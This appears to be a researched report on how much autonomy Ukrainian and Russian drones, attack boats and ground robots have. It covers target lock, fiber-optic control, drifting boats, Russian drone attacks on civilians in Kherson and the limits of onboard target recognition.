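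F-Drones began testing the system in 2025 and has built it into every LITAVR since March 2026. Dozens of companies are working on the same technology for interceptors, according to Brave1, the government's defense technology cluster, and Defender Media notes that manufacturers often see it as a step toward full autonomy. Results are harder to find. DroneXL quotes Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's first deputy prime minister, as crediting Merops, an interceptor from Schmidt's venture, with hit rates as high as 95 percent. That figure describes the best results, so the average was presumably lower.

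### How common it is

In 2024, Ukraine began buying AI-enhanced drones, equal to about half a percent of its drone production. In early June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War judged that neither Ukraine nor Russia had yet used AI drones at scale. It counted target lock among the specific, predictable tasks that are easier to build into a drone because they need little processing power.

Use of target lock grew quickly in the second half of 2025. Pavlov and Hunder reported that by late November, Ukraine had rolled out dozens of such systems, some of them in thousands of drones. By the end of December, NORDA had supplied more than 50,000 of its modules to frontline units, according to the Times. X-Drone, another Ukrainian company, had delivered more than 30,000 AI-enhanced weapons, some of which do more than target lock.

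DroneXL adds the two figures together and says more than 80,000 AI-enhanced weapons were deployed, but the figures are for deliveries. Nobody has published how many of these drones flew or how many pilots switched the software on. At Molloy's 2025 rate of 200,000 FPV drones a month, 80,000 would last less than two weeks. Other companies supply similar systems, so the real share was higher than these two firms' deliveries suggest. The Times reporter still found fully human-controlled drones "far more abundant", and those drones also caused most of the wounds.

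By the summer of 2026, target lock had become an ordinary part of Ukrainian drone warfare. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, writes that FPV drones got AI guidance on a large scale from 2025, and that longer-range fixed-wing drones, such as the Hornet, followed in 2026. He thinks this guidance has largely solved the jamming problem that had disillusioned Jajcay, the Slovak volunteer. Axe gives no percentage, so "everywhere" is his impression, and there is no reliable figure for the share of attacks that use target lock. Russia has also deployed the technology.

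### Who controls a locked drone

| Dimension | FPV drone with target lock | Spiderweb's fallback, as the SSU describes it | LITAVR interceptor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search area | None after the lock | None, since the route is preset | None after the lock |
| Time allowed | 72 seconds from 2 km at 100 km/h, longer in a chase | The rest of the planned flight | 15 to 60 seconds from 2 km in the example above |
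| Target class | Anything the pilot can mark | Aircraft at the chosen bases | Drones in flight |
| Who picks the object and the aim point | The pilot picks the object, and the software roughly settles the aim point | Planners, before launch | The operator confirms a highlighted object |
| Switching targets | Not intended, but the lock can slip | None described | None described |
| Number of attacks | One | One | One |
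| Recall | Only while the link works | None after the signal is lost | Only while the link works |

Most of these settings are narrow, but the FPV drone's software doesn't limit the target class at all. The Times points out that developers could train such software to hunt almost anything, including a bus or a lectern where someone is giving a speech. The pilot's judgement and the unit's orders keep the class narrow.

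Pilots may still control an attack that they can't call off, depending on what control is supposed to achieve. If the aim is for a person to choose what the weapon destroys, the pilot has done that before the link is lost. Soldiers have long used weapons that they can't call back. An artillery shell fired at long range can spend about a minute in the air, not much less than a drone takes to reach a target it locked onto from 2 km away, and the gunner is still responsible for the shell.

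The comparison with a shell is limited because a locked drone follows a truck that drives away, while a shell still lands where the gunner aimed. The drone is therefore more likely to hit the right object, but it may do so in a place the pilot never looked at.

If control should also let people correct a mistake, the pilot no longer has it. Many humanitarians and technologists want a trained person to approve every target and, ideally, to be able to abort the strike. At Borysivka, Lipa and Bober had approved the target but could no longer abort. If someone had walked out of the warehouse with their hands up, the two men could have seen it on the second drone's video but could not have stopped the strike.

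A pilot's control weakens gradually as the lock distance grows. A pilot who locks on to a gun in an empty field from 300 metres has about as much control as most soldiers have over what they fire, but one who uses the same switch to mark a moving van on a busy road from 2 km has much less.

Losing the ability to abort an attack is much more serious if a person didn't choose the target. With target lock, a person has already chosen it, so a lost link removes only the chance to reconsider. X-Drone's founder says his company has developed quadcopters that can attack Russian soldiers with or without a human in the loop, and that pilots can abort attacks on targets the software has selected. When communications fail, however, those drones could find and attack targets on their own, with no human decision about the target. The Times could not establish whether this was already happening.

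## Drones steered through fiber-optic cable

Target lock lets a drone finish its attack after jamming has cut off the pilot. A fiber-optic FPV drone uses no radio link. It trails a glass fiber back to its pilot, who keeps a live picture and full control until impact. Both armies in Ukraine adopted it to counter the same jamming that made target lock attractive, so its use helps show whether they wanted autonomy or just a drone that reached its target.

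### How the cable works

The drone carries a spool of glass fiber about as thin as a human hair. The fiber unwinds behind it in flight and settles on the ground, so the drone doesn't drag the whole length through the air. The fiber carries the pilot's commands to the drone and the camera picture back to the pilot. Devices at each end convert between electrical signals and pulses of light.

A fiber drone's commands and video travel as light through a glass cable instead of by radio, so even a powerful jammer can't disrupt them. Many detectors also miss the drone because they find drones by their radio transmissions. To stop it, soldiers have to shoot it, catch it in a net or break the cable.

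The link also works where radio fails even without jamming. A soldier told Molloy that pilots could fly the drones down hallways and stairs into basements where troops had once felt safe. Wire-guided weapons have existed for decades, as the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Drone Innovations are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction* (2025) points out.

### Range, payload and snagging

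Russian fiber drones could strike targets about 7 km away in early spring 2025 and about 20 km away that summer, according to the same study. Molloy gives a typical range of 15 to 25 km for both armies in January 2026. She cites later cases of 40 to 50 km and reports that Russia is trying to reach 65 km.

A longer cable weighs more, so the drone can carry less explosive. Serhiy Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian electronic warfare specialist, described longer-range fiber drones with warheads of only 1.5 to 3 kg. A warhead that size can immobilize a car and injure the people in it, so these drones are better suited to attacking supply traffic than fortifications.

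The cable can also snag, so Russian pilots in the woods of Russia's Kursk region had to fly slowly, and Ukrainian soldiers shot some of the drones down with shotguns. But trees also block radio signals, so Ukrainian trucks had been fairly safe from drones on the tracks through the Serebryanske Forest until fiber drones appeared there in early 2025. The Institute for the Study of War notes that cables sometimes snag in such terrain, but judges that enough drones get through to disrupt Ukrainian operations. One of Molloy's interviewees said that used cable near Pokrovsk wrapped around the running gear of vehicles and stopped them.

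### Price and supply

A Ukrainian manufacturer told Molloy that his company built a fiber drone in 2022, when a 500-metre spool cost $1,000. Mass-produced Chinese fiber later made such drones affordable, but the price of fiber then rose from about $4 to nearly $30 per kilometre during 2026, according to a Financial Times report relayed in UA.News' *Russia Has Gained an Edge Over Ukraine in Fiber-Optic Cable Procurement* (2026). This raised the cost of fiber for a 30 km flight from about $120 to $900, compared with about $300 for a terminal for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service.

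Soha's *Starlink rẻ hơn cáp quang điều khiển máy bay không người lái* (2026), a Vietnamese report, quotes another Ukrainian manufacturer, Oleksiy Babenko, as putting a 35 km cable at $700 and a Starlink terminal at about $414. Drone makers are competing with AI data center builders for fiber, and factories are short of the glass blanks they draw it from.

China makes more than half of the world's optical fiber. Euromaidan Press' *WP* (2025) cites customs data reviewed by the Washington Post showing that China exported about 528,000 km of fiber-optic cable to Russia in August 2025 and only 116 km to Ukraine. The 116 km would be enough for about six drones carrying 20 km each, so the figure must leave out most of Ukraine's supply. Digi24's *O componentă esențială folosită pe frontul din Ucraina și-a dublat prețul*, a Romanian summary of a Kyiv Post article, explains that Ukrainian companies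 mostly buy Chinese cable through intermediaries in other countries. Russia still has an advantage because it buys centrally and in bulk. It also depends on China, since Ukrainian drones hit Russia's only optical fiber factory in April and May 2025.

### From Kursk to the whole front

Digi24 dates both armies' first experimental use of fiber-optic drones to late 2023. Molloy gives a firmer date, 7 March 2024, when Beskrestnov documented Russian forces flying them. She writes that Ukrainians had copied the drones within a week.

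Russia first used fiber-optic drones in large numbers after Ukrainian troops crossed into the Kursk region in August 2024. Those troops depended on a single supply route, which the drones could watch without being jammed. Ukraine lost 25 percent more vehicles than Russia there and withdrew in March 2025, according to the Atlantic Council's *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine*. It attributes some of those losses to fiber-optic drones but doesn't separate them from losses to artillery and other drones. Fiber-optic drones then spread along the front. Ukraine began catching up by mid-2025, and within months it had approved more than 80 domestic designs.

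Nobody has published fiber's share of drone strikes, and the supply figures differ too much to calculate it from them. The Chinese investment bank Huatai Securities expects drone makers to buy 146 million km of fiber in 2026, up 155 percent, which implies about 57 million km in 2025. At 20 km per drone, that would be enough for nearly 2.9 million drones in 2025 and 7.3 million in 2026. Ukraine plans to build at least 3 million FPV drones of all kinds in 2026 and Russia 3.5 million, so the forecast amount would be more than enough for all of them. The customs figure for August 2025 suggests a much smaller fleet, with enough cable for about 26,000 Russian drones that month.

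Longer cables, waste and stockpiling could explain part of the gap. Schwennesen, who visited a Ukrainian drone workshop in January 2026, found that fiber drones were "no longer niche" but expected FPV drones with analog radio video to keep dominating the front line. Fiber drones are therefore probably a large minority, but this estimate rests on one visit and some inconsistent trade figures.

### A better link or machine guidance

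| | Fiber-optic cable | Target lock |
|---|---|---|
| Protection against jamming | From launch to impact | After the pilot has marked a target |
| Who steers at the end | The pilot | The software |
| Calling off the attack | Possible until impact, unless the cable breaks | Possible only while the radio link works |
| Main physical limit | Length, weight and price of the cable | The camera's view of the target |
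| Pilots needed | One per drone | One per drone, until the lock |

A fiber-optic drone has no more autonomy than an ordinary FPV drone. Armies accepted a smaller warhead and a cable that catches on trees in exchange for a link that could not be jammed. Much of the demand that jamming created was therefore for drones that could reach their targets, whether through autonomy or a cable.

Events in 2026 fit this reading, because people on both sides who lost one link looked for another. When fiber became expensive, some Ukrainian manufacturers turned to radio control and Starlink, which also keep a person in charge of the drone. Russia had already put Starlink terminals on its cheap Molniya attack drones to strike farther than a cable or an ordinary radio allowed, but SpaceX blocked Russian users in Ukraine on 1 February. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide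 Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026) describes Russian forces looking for substitutes, including mesh networks, in which several radios pass a signal along.

But armies also kept buying machine guidance. Ukrainian companies delivered tens of thousands of target lock modules while fiber drones were spreading. The Institute also reports that Russian developers fitted Molniya drones with fiber control and "target acquisition systems" in 2025, but it doesn't say whether any single drone carried both or what the targeting systems did. If one drone did carry both, its makers saw a use for machine help even with a link that couldn't be jammed, which would count against the idea that autonomy is only a fallback. Figures on how often fiber crews let software aim would be better evidence, but none are public.

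One reason cable can't replace autonomy is its limited range. Even a 50 km cable can't reach a refinery hundreds of kilometres away, so long-range drones still need a satellite link or a way to navigate on their own.

The other reason is that every fiber drone needs its own pilot. If a drone flies at 60 km/h, a 20 km flight takes 20 minutes, so ten pilots could make at most 30 attacks an hour, even with unlimited drones and no breaks. At 50 km, each flight takes 50 minutes and the maximum falls to 12 attacks an hour, so a longer cable makes the shortage of pilots worse. Target lock saves pilots little time because it takes over only near the end of the flight. An army short of pilots would therefore want drones that find their own targets even if jamming disappeared.

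### Waiting beside the road

Fiber also lets crews fly a drone to a road or a rooftop, land it and watch through its camera until a vehicle or a person appears, then take off and attack. Soldiers call these "sleeping" or "ambush" drones. Because the cable emits no radio signal, a drone on the ground is very hard to detect. The Institute for the Study of War reports that Russian developers have built a standby mode that can keep a drone dormant for several weeks.

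This extends the time allowed for the attack from minutes to weeks. The drone resembles a mine laid beside the road, except that a person decides when it goes off. The pilot can let an ambulance pass, which a mine can't do, but whether that happens depends on the pilot and the orders.

Reports from the front suggest that the orders are sometimes very broad. In July 2025, the head of the Kupyansk district military administration said that Russian pilots were hunting any vehicle on the roads into the city. The Institute for the Study of War uses the term "human safari" for strikes on any moving vehicle along a road, meant to make the road too dangerous to use. It applies the term to a December 2025 strike that killed a mother and injured her three children in a civilian car on a bridge near Odesa. The weapon may have been a Shahed, so the attack is evidence of the tactic but not of anything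 specific to fiber-optic drones.

### "Any movement is a target"

The best evidence on attacks of this kind comes from Kherson, a city on the Dnipro River across from Russian positions. *They are hunting us* (2025), a report by the UN-appointed Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, draws on interviews with 91 residents of the area and more than 300 videos, 124 of which investigators matched to exact places. The commission found that since July 2024 Russian pilots had been attacking civilians in the city and 16 other localities, killing almost 150 people.

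Most of the drones were modified commercial models that dropped explosives and flew back to be used again. Drones of this type normally fly by radio rather than fiber, but Kherson is relevant here because pilots watched their victims through a camera in real time. In September 2024, a 23-year-old woman cycling toward the city centre noticed a drone following her. She tried to get away, but it dropped an explosive that injured her leg. In some attacks on cars, the pilots waited until the passengers opened the doors. A senior hospital doctor told the investigators that Russian soldiers behaved as if they were on a safari.

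Telegram channels linked to the Russian units posted the videos, along with maps of a "red zone" of about 45.5 square km. One post warned that "any movement is a target" in the zone, and others called any transport there a legitimate target.

These missions were open-ended target pursuit with a human in the loop throughout. Of the seven dimensions, they were narrow only on those concerning human control, since a person picked every victim and could have called off the attack until the explosive fell. The published zone was nearly twice the 25 square km that one drone could search in the half-hour example, and the attacks extended well beyond it, along more than 100 km of riverbank. The target class was anything that moved, the drones could return for more explosives, and the campaign had no announced end.

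The Telegram posts are not written orders, and the people who run a channel can exaggerate what a unit has been told to do. The investigators inferred a policy partly from pilots' use of the same method across a wide area for more than ten months, and from the absence of any sign that Russian authorities had tried to stop it. They concluded that Russian forces had committed murder as a crime against humanity and had attacked civilians mainly to spread terror.

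A second report, by the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine (2025), extended the findings in October to more than 300 km of riverbank in three provinces. It cites local authorities' count of over 200 civilians killed and 2,000 injured since July 2024, and adds forcible transfer of the population to the crimes against humanity. Russia did not answer 35 written requests from the investigators. The investigators also looked into Russian allegations that Ukrainian drones had attacked civilians in occupied areas, but couldn't reach a conclusion without access to the territory.

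UN monitors counted 87 civilians killed and 475 injured by short-range drones in Ukraine in September 2026, or 23 percent of all civilian casualties there that month, according to UA.News' *Russian shelling claimed the lives of 328 people in September* (2026). In October, the drones killed 68 civilians and injured 380, the Bulgarian article *Кървав октомври 2026 г. 95% повече убити цивилни в Украйна* (2026) reports. Casualties fell in Kherson province, perhaps partly because of a temporary local ceasefire. The monthly totals don't separate deliberate attacks from mistakes or show how the drones were controlled.

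Giving such a mission to software would not tighten its limits, and it would remove one of the few it had, since a pilot can chase only one person at a time. It would also make the crime harder to prove. The investigators established intent largely from the video, because the pilot had seen the same footage and could tell that the person on the bicycle was a civilian. If software had chosen her, the video would not prove that anyone had seen her.

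## Uncrewed boats and ground robots in Ukraine

Ukraine has sent remote-controlled boats against the Russian fleet and small wheeled or tracked robots along the paths to its trenches. Their operators face much the same jamming as FPV pilots, and the boats encounter it hundreds of kilometres from home. Like the users of fiber-optic cable, the operators have mostly responded by looking for a link that jamming won't break. Software now steers some of these machines for long stretches, but there is no documented case of a boat or ground robot choosing its own target.

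### A boat's journey

Ukraine has two main families of attack boat. Its military intelligence agency uses the Magura, and the Security Service, which carried out Operation Spiderweb, uses the Sea Baby. The Magura V5 looks like a small motorboat without seats. It is 6 metres long and reportedly carries 250 kg of explosives, according to the BBC's *Ukraine war*.

Group 13, the intelligence unit that runs the Magura boats, analyses the target in detail before a mission, its commander says in Ukrainska Pravda's *The war at sea rages on* (2025). Crews can program the boat in advance for the long crossing. One of the unit's pilots told CNN, in an interview republished by Egypt Independent, that a pilot watches the boat the whole way and often steers the final run by hand. Ukrainska Pravda's *Target and eliminate* (2024) describes operators who may sit for a day or two at a desk in Kyiv with two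 computers and a control panel. They steer through a satellite link, with other channels as backups, and a red switch on the control case sets off the explosive.

RBC-Ukraine says the Magura has "autonomy of up to 60 hours", meaning endurance rather than independence from its pilot. A boat covering the listed range of about 833 km in 60 hours would average 14 km/h, whereas the Magura can reach 80 km/h in an attack. A long mission therefore consists mostly of slow cruising or waiting, which an autopilot can handle without making any decision about targets.

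Kyrylo Budanov, the head of Ukraine's military intelligence in 2024, told Ukrainska Pravda that "constant patrolling is not for us". His agency launched the boats as needed to intercept ships. That mission is narrower than sending a boat to look for any passing target, although a hunt for one warship can last days.

### Who chose the ship

Group 13's uncrewed boats sank the large landing ship Tsezar Kunikov off Crimea on 14 February 2024, although it was not their original target. The boats were hunting a convoy, but the ships began to move a few hours before they arrived, which put the main target out of reach. New intelligence then showed the Tsezar Kunikov heading toward the boats, and their human operators redirected them to attack it.

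Two weeks earlier, the unit had attacked the missile boat Ivanovets in an inlet in Crimea. Ataman, Pleitgen and Tarasova-Markina report in *A Ukrainian pilot outlines how drones powered by jet skis sunk* that it used ten Maguras, six of which hit the ship. The accounts describe a planned attack rather than a swarm that coordinated itself. A member of the development team told Ukrainska Pravda that each boat has a place in the order of attack. The first boats try to stop the ship and later ones try to sink it. In Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *The first drone is a “bully* (2024), Group 13's commander says the first boat only has to start the fight and that it doesn't matter where it hits.

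The attack on the patrol ship Sergey Kotov in March 2024 shows why choosing a target could be difficult for software. The Russian crew manoeuvred between civilian vessels in the Kerch Strait to evade the uncrewed boats. Five Maguras immobilized and sank the ship, according to the commander. A program trained to find large ships might have targeted a freighter instead. Warships are fairly easy to recognize from a distance in daylight, but this attack took place at night, and a camera on a 6-metre boat sits close to the water.

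The unit that carried out the attacks provided these accounts, and it has reason to praise its pilots. But it has no obvious reason to hide automation, since Ukrainian agencies and manufacturers readily advertise AI.

### What happens when the link drops

The first raid by Ukrainian sea drones, in September 2022, failed because the boats depended entirely on Starlink and could not finish the mission without it. Euromaidan Press' *UP* (2024) relays eyewitness accounts that the connection stopped 70 km from Sevastopol. But DW reports that Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, said the company had never activated coverage there, so it had nothing to switch off.

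The same weakness appeared at much closer range in the Magura's first success. In May 2023 a group of boats sailed more than 500 km to reach the Russian reconnaissance ship Ivan Khurs. The general in charge of the agency's drones told Ukrainska Pravda that the connection failed about 100 metres from the ship, leaving his operators unable to see or steer. A boat travelling at 80 km/h covers that distance in four and a half seconds, and software like the target lock on FPV drones could probably have held the course for that long. Instead, the operators waited for the link to return and then chased the ship for hours, while some boats ran out of fuel and gunfire damaged others. The general says the boats eventually reached the ship.

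The developers responded mainly by duplicating the communication channels, so that one takes over when another fails. Group 13's commander told the BBC that the boats can overcome Russian jamming, but he wouldn't explain how. Backup links are the most likely explanation, though he may also have been keeping some form of automatic guidance secret.

Uncrewed boats that lose every link have sometimes drifted. Forces News' *Idle Ukrainian unmanned surface vessel found by Russia* describes footage of a Magura floating with attack drones still in its compartments, apparently after it lost contact with its controller. According to United24 Media, Ukrainian intelligence claims that another drifted after Russian jamming, then exploded when five Russian divers handled it, killing all five. These cases suggest that a boat that loses contact does not search for a ship on its own. However, they are a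 biased sample, because a boat that continued by itself and exploded against its target would not be found adrift.

A drifting boat also remains a hazard indefinitely. In December 2025, Romanian military divers neutralized an object near the port of Constanța that their ministry identified as a Sea Baby-type boat. United24 Media also reported that Ukraine's Security Service denied having lost any. Newer Sea Babies have several self-destruct systems to prevent capture, which could also limit how long a lost boat stays dangerous if they work without a communications link.

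The Sea Baby is the strongest candidate for a boat with greater autonomy. A crew steers it from a van, but Military Times' *Ukraine is launching strike-drones from everything* (2026) reports that its AI-assisted targeting and navigation let it operate autonomously when jamming cuts or weakens the link. "Operate" could mean following waypoints to a port, homing on a ship that the crew had already marked, or finding a ship unaided. Only in the last case would the software choose the target, and there is no public account of a Sea Baby doing this.

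### Guns, missiles and drones on boats

The Security Service unveiled an upgraded Sea Baby in October 2025, with a stabilized machine-gun turret on one version and a rocket launcher on another. A general said the boats also had "AI-assisted friend-or-foe targeting", according to the Associated Press report in Castanet's *Ukraine unveils upgraded sea drone it says can strike anywhere*. Such software goes beyond navigation because it helps distinguish enemies from other objects. The word "assisted" suggests that a person still decides whether to fire, but the report doesn't describe the sequence from targeting to firing.

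The Magura V7 carries anti-aircraft missiles. In May 2025, Group 13 used it against Russian Su-30 fighters near Novorossiysk and claimed to have shot down two. The missiles are heat-seeking, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Ukrainian maritime drone shoots down Russian fighter jet in ‘historic strike’* (2025). After somebody decides to attack a particular aircraft and the missile is launched, it steers itself for a few seconds, much as a drone with target lock does. Fighter pilots have fired missiles of this type since the 1950s.

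Boats that carry FPV drones extend the reach of human pilots. According to Russian accounts relayed by Military Times, a Sea Baby carries six to eight of these drones in its side compartments, some with fiber-optic cables. The cable connects the drone only to the boat, so a pilot ashore still depends on the boat's own link. In August 2026, a Magura launched FPV drones that reportedly hit equipment from two Russian radar systems in Crimea, according to TechRadar's *Ukraine’s naval drones are moving beyond ships*.

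Ukraine's navy has a third type of boat, the Sargan 3000. In 2026 the navy claimed to have won the first battle between uncrewed boats, saying a Sargan had used its gun turret to sink a Russian boat. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine triumphs in 'first-ever' drone-vs-drone boat battle* (2026) calls the turret "automatic", but that doesn't establish that the turret selected its target. Another Ukrainian unit had detected the Russian boat, and the video doesn't show who fired.

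Underwater drones need autonomy more than any of these, because radio barely penetrates seawater. On 15 December 2025, the Security Service's Sub Sea Baby struck a submarine at its pier in Novorossiysk. Russia denied any damage, but Military Times reports that satellite images showed a crater in the pier and the submarine lying lower in the water. Sidharth Kaushal, a naval expert quoted in RUSI's *Ukraine and Russia*, suggests the drone may have travelled partly on the surface and dived for the last stretch. If so, it may have had no link to its operators during its final approach. But the submarine was moored in a known position, so the drone could have hit it without searching for a target.

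### Why driving is harder than flying

CSIS found that autonomous navigation had advanced much further in the air than on land or at sea, and that Ukrainian companies had barely begun to use it in ground robots.

A position error of 3 metres hardly matters to a drone 100 metres up, with almost nothing in its way, but on a narrow track it puts a ground robot in a ditch. The robot has to recognize branches, wire, craters and wrecks, and the ground may give way. Deep mud and firm earth can look alike in a camera image, and the difference may become clear only when the wheels start to spin. A drone that takes a wrong turn loses a few seconds, whereas a robot that bogs down may need another machine to tow it out.

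Steering by radio is harder too. A drone usually loses its clear line to the pilot only near the end of a flight, but a robot with an antenna half a metre above the ground may never have one. Even on perfectly smooth ground, the curve of the Earth sets a limit. The radio horizon in kilometres is roughly 4.1 times the sum of the square roots of the two antenna heights in metres:

- With antennas at 0.5 and 2 metres, it is 4.1 × (0.71 + 1.41), or about 9 km.
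- With a drone at 100 metres and the same operator, it is 4.1 × (10 + 1.41), or about 47 km.

Real terrain shortens both distances, and shortens the robot's much more. A satellite terminal or a relay drone helps because the signal then comes from above. Kirichenko (2026), in *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026*, writes that ground robots are harder to jam than aerial drones. A robot that is hard to jam can still lose its signal behind a hill.

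For uncrewed vehicles, the sea is somewhere between air and land in difficulty. Boats face few obstacles and have an open view of the sky, but one Magura developer told Ukrainska Pravda that pounding waves made it very hard to keep a weapon steady enough to aim.

### Twenty kilometres with little driving

In October 2026, Lava, a Ukrainian National Guard regiment, reported that a supply robot had driven 93 percent of a 20 km route by itself in combat conditions, with an operator driving the remaining 1.4 km. According to *93% of route without operator*, an article on Censor.NET, another robot first drove the route and built a three-dimensional model of it using lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. The supply robot followed this model and used its cameras to detect the road, its edges and any obstacles. The operator could still change the route or the speed.

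Other outlets left out the operator's role. UNIAN's *The world's first unmanned combat mission* reported that the robot travelled nearly 20 km "without human intervention", and UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026) made much the same claim. The regiment's own account is more modest, and more believable because it describes where the software needed help.

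The robot's autonomy in this run is limited to holding a course. It can go only where another robot has already been, and a shell can change the road an hour after the scan. But the regiment also wants one "dispatcher" to manage several robots. If operators had to drive only 7 percent of the distance, one person could in theory run about 14 robots. The real number would be far lower, because several robots can get stuck at the same time and somebody has to watch for mines and drones.

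### Supplies, the wounded and mines

Russian drones have made it extremely dangerous to drive trucks through the kill zone, the belt on both sides of the front where drones can hit almost anything that moves. Ukrainian units logged 31,398 ground robot missions in October 2026, more than four times the 7,511 in January, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). That is about 1,000 a day, and the vast majority were supply runs. Some of the growth may reflect better record-keeping, because units earn points toward new equipment for each confirmed mission and so have a reason to log every trip. The total also doesn't separate trips driven by software from those driven by people.

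Evacuation by ground robot is much rarer. In May 2025 the Khartiia Brigade evacuated a wounded soldier along a 12 km route on a converted supply robot (Hubina, 2025, *Khartiia Brigade successfully evacuates wounded soldier thanks to ground robot*). Robots carry out no more than 0.3 percent of all medical evacuations, according to UA.News. They move slowly over open ground, and a platoon commander quoted by UNIAN says the wounded don't always agree to ride on one. The Lava regiment expects evacuation to be a next step for its self-driving system. Losing the link is more serious during an evacuation than on a supply run, because a robot that stops when this happens leaves a wounded person in the open.

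Novyny.LIVE's *Ukraine's Drone Force hits 77,000 enemy targets in October* reports that Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, listed mine-laying among the robots' daily tasks. The mines have more autonomy than the robots that lay them, because a soldier can steer the robot all the way and choose the exact spot for each mine, but nobody controls the mine after that.

### Armed robots and the attack near Lyptsi

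In the attack near Lyptsi in December 2024, some ground robots cleared mines and others fired machine guns, and the remaining robots then returned behind Ukrainian lines. CSIS calls this the first "fully unmanned" operation, although people were operating the robots remotely. Hubina describes a Khartiia operation from the same period, apparently this one, as taking place "without human intervention". That is true only of the ground where the fighting took place, since soldiers away from the danger were still driving the robots and firing their guns.

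Similar attacks have followed. The Ukrainian news channel 24 Kanal reports that an assault near Lyman in 2026 involved 28 ground robots. The channel doesn't describe how soldiers controlled them, which can't be inferred from the number of robots.

In the longest reported mission, a single robot with a machine gun held a front-line position for 45 days in late 2025 with no soldier beside it, according to Ukrainian officers. Kirichenko describes it as remote-controlled and says it needed maintenance and ammunition every 48 hours, about 22 times in all. Those visits gave people regular chances to change its orders or withdraw it.

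CSIS reports that Ukrainian companies fit turrets, which can be mounted on trucks or ground robots, with recognition software that makes their aim and fire more precise. In the least autonomous version, the software marks a target and keeps the barrel on it while a soldier decides whether to shoot. A turret that also fired without approval would be an automatic sentry gun, but CSIS doesn't describe any turret doing so. Before the first shot, video of a turret tracking a soldier wouldn't show whether it needed approval to fire.

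Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Defense Ministry's AI center, told the Associated Press that the goal is effectiveness in battle rather than complete autonomy, according to UNIAN. He also said that AI can automate some of the steps leading to an attack, which could allow turrets to do more.

### How narrow the missions are

| Dimension | Explosive boat | Self-driving supply robot | Armed ground robot |
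|---|---|---|---|
| Search area | Wide, but people and intelligence reports locate the ship | None, since it follows a scanned route | The ground within range of its gun |
| Time allowed | Up to about 60 hours at sea | One trip | 45 days in the longest reported case |
| Target class | Whatever commanders allow | None | Whatever the operator accepts |
| Who picks the object and the aim point | Planners and operators | Does not apply | The operator, in the documented cases |
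| Switching targets | Operators can redirect it | Does not apply | Up to the operator |
| Number of attacks | One | None | As many as ammunition allows |
| Recall | While a link works | While a link works | While a link works |

The boats' range of targets has widened more than any other setting. Group 13's commander said the unit at first considered only Russian Navy ships, then added small patrol boats as large warships disappeared from the open sea. "We are already working on all targets," he said in Militarnyi's *Russia has no significant capabilities to use naval drones*. The number of attacks per boat has also grown, because a boat with a gun, missiles or a load of FPV drones can strike more than once and return to port. Commanders and engineers made both changes, while operators continued to choose the targets. A shortage of Russian ships explains the wider range of targets better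 than any advance in software.

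## What small onboard computers can recognize

In the documented cases, people chose the targets for Ukraine's boats and ground robots. Before a machine can make that choice, it has to recognize objects in a camera image, a task called automatic target recognition. On a cheap drone, the recognition software runs on a module about the size of a bar of soap and makes mistakes. These limits affect how well a drone tells objects apart much more than how far an army can send it, so they may not keep drones on narrow missions if commanders want broader ones.

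### How a network learns to mark a truck

CSIS breaks recognition into three steps. The software detects something of interest, classifies it as a vehicle or a person, for example, and tracks it from one image to the next. Target lock handles the tracking after a pilot has picked an object, so detecting and classifying are what recognition adds. Older systems compared the picture with templates that engineers had prepared. Newer ones mostly use a neural network, a program whose internal settings change during training:

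1. People collect images, draw a box around each object of interest and label it "tank" or "truck". International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* puts the usual number at thousands of images, with classes as broad as "military truck" or "person".
2. The network processes the images and produces its own boxes and labels.
3. A training program measures how far these are from the human ones, adjusts the network's settings slightly to reduce the difference, and repeats the process many thousands of times.
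4. Engineers test the network on images left out of the training, then copy it to the drone.

In flight, the network typically marks each object with a box, a class and a confidence score, such as "truck, 0.83". The score reflects how strongly that part of the picture resembles the trucks in the training images. It doesn't mean there is an 83 percent chance that the object is a truck, especially if the light or the viewing angle differs from those images. Someone also has to set a minimum score, below which the software ignores a mark. Lowering that minimum, like lowering Lavender's threshold in Gaza, means the software finds more real targets but also makes more mistakes.

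The classes a network is trained to recognize matter as much as its score. *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums* (Shuvo, Panth and colleagues, 2026) describes a small network trained on 1,700 drone images with seven classes: artillery, missile, radar, multiple rocket launcher, soldier, tank and vehicle. It has no class for civilians, so it can either mark a farmer as a soldier or leave him unmarked. The Ukrainian ZIR kit has classes for civilian cars and minivans, which could help a crew exclude them from attack.

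A network of this kind can't learn a new class of object in flight. If it encounters a type of vehicle that was missing from its training images, it either ignores the vehicle or labels it as whatever it most resembles. Adding a class takes new images and more training on the ground. According to CSIS, the developers of Zvook, a Ukrainian system of microphones that recognizes drones and missiles by their sound, need about a week to gather enough recordings of a new type of drone, after which they update the stations remotely.

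The software also has no information about the purpose of the war. Both armies drive T-72 tanks, so correctly recognizing one doesn't establish whose it is. A burned-out tank may still look like a tank. The system that the Ukrainian pilot Mex described can recognize a car or a motorcycle, but neither label indicates who is riding in it.

### Why the models are small

Video contains 30 or more images a second, each with millions of pixels, according to CSIS. A data center can run a large network on all of that, but a drone's computer has to be light, cheap and fast. If it takes half a second to process an image, a drone flying at 100 km/h moves 14 metres between results. Civilian engineers face the same limit. *A Review of Vision-Based Vehicle Detection for UAV-Based Traffic Monitoring* (2026) uses small and medium versions of popular networks because drones have little computing power on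 board.

Heat is a related problem, because a chip turns nearly all the electricity it uses into heat. In a small case, the chip may have to slow down unless the drone carries extra metal to cool it. A small AI computer typically draws 10 to 25 watts, while the motors of a loaded quadcopter need several hundred, so the battery limits recognition mainly by limiting how long the drone can stay in the air.

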